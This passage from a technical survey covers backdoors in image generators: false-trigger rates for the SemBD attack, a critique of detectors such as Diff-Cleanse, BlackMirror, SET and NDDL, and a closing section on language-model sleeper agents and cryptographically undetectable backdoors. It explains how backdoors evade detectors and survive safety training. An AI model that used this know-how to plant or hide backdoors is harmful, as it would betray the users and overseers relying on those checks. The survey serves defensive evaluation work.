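| No scene | 0.73 | 17.8% | 0.92 | 30.0% |
| No action | 0.76 | 14.5% | 0.93 | 13.4% |
| No subject | 0.66 | 7.0% | 0.91 | 37.8% |
| No object | 0.72 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 0.0% |
| Two parts missing | 0.72 | 0.0% | 0.89 | 2.0% |
| Three parts missing | 0.50 | 0.0% | 0.84 | 0.0% |
| Similar meaning | 0.68 | 6.2% | 0.91 | 8.0% |
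| Unrelated | 0.19 | 0.0% | 0.78 | 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that lower similarity generally leads to fewer false triggers. This holds at the extremes, but in between, similarity predicts the false-trigger rate poorly. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts that omit the scene, the object or two parts all have similarities of 0.72 or 0.73, but their false-trigger rates are 17.8%, 3.0% and zero, respectively. In SDXL, prompts without the subject have the same similarity as prompts with a similar meaning, but nearly five times the rate.

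The similarity scores also aren't comparable between the two models. An unrelated prompt scores 0.78 in SDXL, almost as high as another wording of the full trigger in Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.81). So a tester can't treat every prompt below a single threshold, such as 0.75, as safe in both models.

Which part is missing also matters, and the effect differs between models. Leaving out the subject was fairly safe in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but gave the highest rate in SDXL. This comparison used only one trigger, so it isn't clear whether the difference comes from the models or the particular scene.

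The researchers report testing 100 prompts of each kind, but several of the rates aren't whole percentages, as they would be with one picture per prompt. They may have generated several pictures per prompt. Pictures from the same prompt aren't fully independent, so the rates would then be less certain than the number of pictures suggests.

The zero for unrelated prompts comes from a test of only 100 prompts, which can't rule out a false trigger rate of up to about 3%. A rate that high is unlikely here, given the zeros for prompts with three parts missing, but a user who made a million pictures would want a much larger test.

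### An overall false trigger rate depends on the prompts

For the same training setting, Chen and colleagues give overall false trigger rates of 3.04% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.72% for SDXL. The plain averages of the eight rows in the table are about twice as high, at 6.1% and 11.4%. Averaging only the four rows with one part missing gives 10.6% and 20.3%. All of these could be called the false trigger rate for incomplete or absent triggers, and they differ because the mix of prompts differs.

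The overall false-trigger rates may also be low because the test resembles the training. SemBD's training includes a term that preserves the clean model's response to fragments of the trigger, to keep the backdoor from activating too easily. Chen and colleagues describe building the false-trigger test from the same kind of fragments, but they made the prompts in the table by altering new paraphrases. If the overall rates come from fragments used in training, they would underestimate false triggers on unfamiliar wording. Testing on prompts not used in training avoids this problem.

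Without the protective term, the false trigger rates were 77.8% and 80.9%. Attack success was 100% in both models with or without the term, so measuring only attack success would not have shown whether a backdoor fires on most fragments or on a few.

At stronger protection settings, attack success in SDXL fell as low as 72.6%, and the false trigger rate at that setting was 10.3%, higher than with moderate protection. Lu and colleagues found a more extreme case in May 2026. On two style-adapted models, a fixed penalty meant to preserve clean behaviour got its best clean scores only by preventing the trigger from working at all.

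False triggers this frequent are easy to find with prompts that leave out one part of the trigger scene, but general prompts will rarely reveal them. Suppose one caption in 10,000 describes the scene with one part missing. At the 10.6% rate for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a false trigger would turn up about once in 94,000 pictures, and a 5,000-picture FID test would have about a 5% chance of containing one. A user who asked for a cat chasing a butterfly, without mentioning a garden, would set off the backdoor 17.8% of the time. If each picture has the same independent chance, ten such requests would have an 86% chance of setting it off at least once. The chance could be lower with one prompt repeated ten times, because some wordings may never activate the backdoor, so a tester should vary the wording as well as the seed.

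## Detectors that look for the trigger instead of judging quality

A user who downloads a model knows neither the trigger nor the target. Rawat and colleagues' search for GAN backdoors and Chen and Zhu's tests of nearby prompts both need at least a good guess at the target. Researchers have since built detectors for diffusion models that require no knowledge of the trigger or the target.

A model-level test checks the model before anyone relies on it, usually by trying to reconstruct a trigger. An input-level test runs alongside the model and checks each prompt as it arrives. Only a model-level test can help a user decide whether to accept a download, because an input-level test cannot detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

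### Reconstructing a trigger

A reliable trigger makes the model produce the same picture from any noise. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, turned this into a test for diffusion models that take no prompt. Their program looks for a pattern that makes the pictures lose their variety:

1. It draws a batch of ordinary noise (100 samples for a model that makes 32 × 32 pixel pictures) and a random pattern as its first guess at the trigger.
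2. It adds the same pattern to every sample and runs the model on all of them.
3. It compares the pictures using CLIP. If more than half of them are near-copies of one another, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, the program reports a backdoor and stops.
4. Otherwise, it adjusts the pattern to make the pictures more alike and goes back to step 2, for up to 100 rounds.

The adjustment in step 4 makes this number as small as possible:

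loss = (1 − average similarity between pictures) + λ × entropy penalty

The search includes the entropy penalty because clean models also have patterns that make every picture alike. Those pictures are usually a flat colour or static, whereas an attacker's target is normally something a person would recognise. Entropy is very low for a flat colour and very high for static, so the penalty steers the search away from both. Adding it raised the share of models the test classified correctly from between 51% and 75%, depending on the attack, to between 97% and 100%.

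The reconstructed pattern usually looks nothing like the attacker's trigger. In examples with the eyeglasses and stop-sign triggers, the search found different patterns that still set off the backdoor. A user who repeatedly sees the target appear has strong evidence of a backdoor, even without knowing the real trigger.

### Diff-Cleanse and its predecessors

Elijah (An and colleagues, 2023) also reconstructs a trigger. It looks for a pattern whose effect on the noise persists during denoising, then uses a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models to decide whether the result is suspicious. TERD (2024) reconstructs the trigger with a different method and uses it to check both models and inputs. Jiang and colleagues describe TERD but compare their test only with Elijah.

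The researchers used 177 clean models and 196 backdoored ones. In the table, "correct" is the share of models the test classified correctly, and "trigger works" is the share of pictures that matched the target when the researchers used the reconstructed trigger.

| Attack and model | Elijah, correct | Elijah, trigger works | Diff-Cleanse, correct | Diff-Cleanse, trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
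| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 56% | 100% | 90% |
| BadDiffusion, faces | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR-10, fast samplers | 62% | 9% | 97% | 83% |
| VillanDiffusion, faces, fast samplers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR-10, score-based model | 100% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| VillanDiffusion, faces, latent diffusion model | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, one target picture | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
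| TrojDiff, target class in the training data | – | – | 100% | 71% |
| TrojDiff, target class outside the training data | – | – | 100% | 73% |

Elijah classified every model correctly in the tests of VillanDiffusion on face models with fast samplers, but it never recovered a working trigger. A user would have been warned about a backdoored model without an image to confirm the warning.

Diff-Cleanse did at least as well as Elijah wherever the researchers ran both, but the test conditions helped it. The researchers assume a user who knows nothing about the attack, yet they used the slow standard sampler for BadDiffusion models and a fast one for the others. BadDiffusion's backdoor mostly stops working with fast samplers, so a user who picked one could miss it. They also lowered the similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 when the target was a class of pictures rather than a single picture. A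 user who didn't know the attack or its target would have to try several combinations of sampler and threshold, and each extra try adds another chance of a false alarm.

The search took two to eight minutes per backdoored CIFAR-10 model on one V100 graphics processor, while training the model took 18 to 51 hours. Clean models probably take longer to check, because the search stops early only when it finds something.

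Jiang and colleagues also tested Diff-Cleanse against an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the model to respond similarly to clean and triggered noise. It still detected the backdoor, but this countermeasure doesn't address the main signal, the loss of variety in triggered pictures. A backdoor whose triggered pictures stay varied would be a harder test. For example, a text-to-image model could be made to draw a cat instead of a dog, and the cats could appear in any pose or setting.

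Once the program has a working trigger, it can repair the model. It removes the 1% to 2% of channels (groups of units that process one feature) that respond most strongly to the trigger compared with clean input, then retrains the rest on ordinary pictures that the model generated. This repair cut the success rate of a BadDiffusion backdoor to about zero, whereas clipping during sampling only weakens it. The repair raised FID by 2.8 to 4.1 points, so a user who compared the two versions by FID would choose the one with the backdoor.

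### BlackMirror: a mismatch that persists

A program can't adjust words a little at a time the way it can adjust noise, and the number of possible prompts is enormous, so much of the recent work on text-to-image models uses input-level tests.

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses only prompts and pictures, so it works even on a model that runs on someone else's server. The test looks for two signs of a backdoor: the picture shows something not described in the prompt, and the same thing keeps appearing when the rest of the prompt changes.

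In one of their test attacks, the phrase "beautiful cat" makes the model draw a zebra. Suppose a user asks for a beautiful cat next to a backpack:

- A language model lists the objects in the prompt, a cat and a backpack. A second model, which can interpret images, lists the objects in the picture five times. BlackMirror keeps the objects that appear in at least three lists, a zebra and a backpack.
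- The backpack appears in both lists, so BlackMirror treats it as safe. The missing cat and the unrequested zebra are suspicious.
- BlackMirror writes new versions of the prompt with safe objects removed at random and generates five more pictures. It then checks each picture for the zebra and the cat. If the zebra is almost certainly in all five, or the cat is almost certainly missing from all five, it flags the prompt.

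The extra pictures are essential because clean generators often add a tree or leave out an object. When the researchers turned off the last step, which uses these pictures, BlackMirror raised a false alarm on 93% of clean prompts, compared with 15% when the step was on. BlackMirror uses separate questions to check for styles and pasted patches.

On eight attacks against Stable Diffusion 1.5, BlackMirror detected 95% of triggered prompts on average. UFID, an older test that also needs only prompts and pictures, detected 80% and had a false alarm rate of 49%. UFID looks for pictures that are too similar to one another, which works when a backdoor produces a fixed target picture but not when it swaps an object or changes the style.

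These percentages are less precise than they look. The paper describes generating 200 prompts for each pair of objects, but BlackMirror's rates are consistent with a test of 50 prompts per attack. If so, the best false alarm rate, 0%, means no false alarms in 27 clean prompts, and the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

In a second set of tests, BlackMirror detected only 52% of the prompts in which a backdoor turned a motorbike into a bike. The wording may be partly responsible, because the language model has instructions to treat synonyms as a match and "bike" can mean a motorbike.

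Removing safe objects could also remove part of a trigger, such as SemBD's scene of a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. If the triggered picture still showed a garden, BlackMirror might treat the garden as safe and delete it from the prompt. SemBD's backdoor usually doesn't activate without the garden, so the mismatch would seem inconsistent and BlackMirror would probably dismiss it.

### SET: disturbing the model's attention

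A user who has the weights can look inside the model as it works. In most text-to-image models, the prompt influences the picture through cross-attention. Each part of the picture gives every word a score, and the model converts the scores into weights that determine how much each word counts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, multiply these scores by a factor λ and measure how much the result changes:

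response = softmax(λ · S) · V

S holds the scores, V holds the information from each word, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Setting λ to 1 gives the normal response. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, their normal weights are 0.73 and 0.27. With λ at 0.2, the weights become 0.55 and 0.45, so the words count almost equally. With λ at 7, the first word gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

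The detector, called SET, applies five values of λ between 0.2 and 20 during the first five denoising steps. It records how far the response moves for each value, and these measurements form the prompt's profile. SET learns the region where normal profiles fall using 1,000 clean prompts and no triggered ones, then flags any prompt whose profile is outside that region.

Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SET had an average AUROC of 0.951 and an average accuracy of 84.8%. The two measures differ most for IBA, which uses sentence structure as its trigger. SET's AUROC on IBA was 0.929, but its accuracy was only 64.9%, when guessing would give 50%. SET therefore gave most triggered prompts higher suspicion scores than clean ones, but it misplaced the threshold for flagging a prompt, which users depend on in daily use.

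The results also change erratically with the number of clean prompts that SET learns from:

| Clean prompts | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.378 | 54.9% |
| 800 | 0.618 | 63.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.951 | 84.8% |
| 1,200 | 0.445 | 62.1% |
| 1,500 | 0.701 | 74.7% |

The researchers argue that too few prompts describe normal behaviour poorly and too many make the normal region too large. That could explain a gentle peak around 1,000, but not a collapse at 1,200 followed by a recovery at 1,500. SET is just as sensitive to other settings. Using three denoising steps instead of five lowered the AUROC to 0.420, which means that SET usually scored triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. The researchers could choose good settings because they had triggered prompts to test on, but a user has none and couldn't tell a good setting from a bad one.

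### NDDL: predicting the next denoising step

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, trained a small network to learn what normal denoising looks like, whereas some detectors look for a particular abnormality. Their method, NDDL, summarises the model's state at every step with measurements of the cross-attention, the half-finished picture and the estimated noise. These include how widely the attention is spread over the words and how much the picture has changed since the previous step.

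The network learns from clean prompts to predict each summary from the one before. For a new prompt, NDDL compares the predicted summaries with the actual ones. It averages the prediction errors over short runs of steps and uses the largest average as the prompt's score. Averaging over the whole process worked less well because the normal steps diluted the effect of a brief disturbance. NDDL flags a prompt if its score is well above the usual range for clean prompts.

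The paper gives an argument for why this should work. Suppose the network's prediction error is at most η for normal denoising, and the trigger disturbs a step by δ. The error is then at most η on a clean prompt and at least δ − η on a triggered one, so the two ranges cannot overlap if δ is more than 2η. A backdoor that disturbs the process less than that may still be detectable, but the argument doesn't guarantee it.

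NDDL classified 96.8% to 99.0% of prompts correctly across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It did about as well on the larger SDXL, but its accuracy was lower on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (91.2%) and PixArt-α (92.3%), which use a different network design. All three kinds of measurement contributed. In a test on one attack, none was more than 64% accurate alone, but together they reached 99%.

NDDL can also locate the trigger. It replaces one word at a time with a word that carries little meaning, such as "the" or "of", and checks whether the score drops. It identified a one-token trigger exactly in 98.8% of cases and a whole-sentence trigger in 89.2%.

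### Comparing the 2026 methods

The input-level tests differ in what they need and what they cost:

| Test | Signal | What the user needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMirror | A mismatch that survives changes to the prompt | Prompts and pictures, plus two other AI models | About 25 seconds per prompt |
| SET | Unusual changes when attention is rescaled | The weights and 1,000 clean prompts | No run time given |
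| NDDL | Denoising steps that are hard to predict | The weights and a set of clean prompts | No run time given |

BlackMirror takes about 25 seconds per prompt, so a busy service would need about 71 hours to check 10,000 prompts on the researchers' hardware, which had two graphics processors. SET adds work only during the first few denoising steps, and NDDL mainly observes a picture that the model is making anyway, so both could need less computation per prompt.

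None of the three papers tests either of the other two methods, but all three test their detectors on the BadT2I, EvilEdit and Rickrolling attacks. They also all include an older detector, NaviT2I, which monitors how individual neurons react to each word. The table gives each method's accuracy, followed by NaviT2I's accuracy in the same paper. The figures in the BlackMirror column are calculated from the detection and false alarm rates in its paper.

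| Attack | BlackMirror / NaviT2I | SET / NaviT2I | NDDL / NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 88% / 88% | 99.3% / 93.1% | 99.0% / 96.3% |
| EvilEdit | 88% / 72% | 65.1% / 61.2% | 98.5% / 94.8% |
| Rickrolling | 98% / 92% | 97.9% / 88.2% | 98.2% / 88.0% |

Most of NDDL's apparent 33-point lead over SET on EvilEdit could come from the test conditions, because NaviT2I's accuracy on the same attack varies from 61.2% to 94.8% between the papers. The prompts, the versions of Stable Diffusion and the details of the attacks all differed.

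On EvilEdit, SET improved on NaviT2I by 3.9 points and NDDL by 3.7. NDDL's gain is more impressive because it eliminated about 70% of NaviT2I's errors, while SET eliminated only about 10%. BlackMirror gained 16 points on this attack without access to the weights. No detector is clearly the best across the three attacks.

The SET and NDDL papers don't report false alarm rates, but their accuracy figures set an upper limit. Both used equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, so the false alarm rate is at most twice the error rate, and only if every error was a false alarm. For NDDL on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this limit is between 2% and 6.4%, depending on the attack. For SET on EvilEdit, it is almost 70%, which is too high to be useful.

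### Why most alarms could be false

In these experiments, about half of the models or prompts had a backdoor or trigger. In a public repository the share is presumably much smaller, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, a rate assumed only for this example, and that a test detects 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models:

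| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All models | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or about 2%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = b·d ÷ (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the share of models with a backdoor, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

An alarm still raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 1.9%, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 19,000. If a user already put the chance at 10%, perhaps because the publisher had released a backdoored model before, an alarm from the same test would raise it to 68%.

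The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct at the assumed rate of 1 backdoored model in 1,000. Confirming a rate below 0.1% would take around 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. Even if Diff-Cleanse had raised no false alarms on its 177 clean models, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 1.7%, and then only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

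A second alarm from an independent test with the same error rates would raise the chance of a backdoor from 2% to about 27%. But the same harmless oddity may set off both detectors, in which case the second alarm adds little. A reconstructed trigger is better evidence because a person can look at the images it produces.

False alarms are also a daily problem for input-level tests. At BlackMirror's average false-alarm rate, a service that received 10,000 clean prompts a day would wrongly flag about 1,500 of them. Refusing all of those requests would annoy users far more than the backdoor's effect on ordinary pictures would.

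### Backdoors that querying cannot find

Researchers have since reported attacks that escape particular detectors. A better detector might catch them, but there are theoretical reasons to think that some backdoors would escape any test that only queries the model.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can have a backdoor that is impractical to activate without a secret key. Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless the fine details of the input contain a valid signature, so finding an input that activates the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature, which nobody knows how to do in a practical amount of time.

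Searches like Diff-Cleanse's approach the trigger gradually, which works because a nearly correct pattern already makes the pictures somewhat more alike. If the backdoor checks for a signature instead, an input with an almost valid signature gets a normal output, which gives the search no indication that it is getting closer.

The proof is about classifiers, and it is unclear whether anyone has proved an equivalent result for image generators. The argument about querying doesn't seem to require the output to be a label, since a prompt or an array of noise could also carry a signature. Hiding the signature check from someone who has the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that inspecting the weights can fail to reveal a backdoor, but only for certain simpler kinds of model, and a diffusion model is trained very differently. If someone simply added a check to a generator,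 it might be as visible as the hidden second generator that Rawat and colleagues considered.

Input-level tests have an advantage here because they examine the real trigger when the attacker uses it, so they don't have to find it first. BlackMirror could detect that the picture didn't match the prompt. But if the signature depended on the exact prompt, any change to the wording would invalidate it. The mismatch would then disappear from the new pictures, and BlackMirror would treat the original mismatch as random.

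### The same problem in language models

Backdoored language models are also hard to catch with ordinary tests because they behave normally under almost all conditions, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The paper also cites work by the AI company Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor, much as fine-tuning on clean pictures failed to remove BadDiffusion's.

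Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could backdoor a capable AI agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The researchers found that advanced AI agents could detect the edits by looking for anomalies in the weights. This method is closer to Rawat and colleagues' inspection of GAN weights than to a quality check, and it doesn't require guessing the trigger.

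*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses coding agents, which write and run software. A poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's computer, which is a more direct consequence than an unwanted picture.

### What checking the file can prove

Provenance checks verify where a model came from instead of testing how it behaves. A publisher can compute a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and sign it with a secret key. A user who downloads the file computes its hash again and checks it against the signature. If they match, the file is the one the publisher signed.

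This protects against someone who tampers with a good model after its release, for example by uploading an altered copy to another site. It takes seconds and has practically no false alarms.

Checking the publisher's signature offers no protection in the download-and-accept scenario, where the publisher is the attacker and the signature would be genuine. It also doesn't help if an honest publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because the backdoor was already in the model when the publisher signed it.

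Provenance is still useful after someone discovers a backdoor. A repository can use the model's hash to identify identical copies, remove them, and warn the people who downloaded them. The signature shows whose key signed the model. The hash won't match a fine-tuned version, because its weights are different, even though the backdoor may have survived.

A publisher can also sign a record of the training data and code, but an attacker can sign a false one. Verifying the record by repeating the training would cost as much as training the model from scratch, which the user downloaded a model to avoid.
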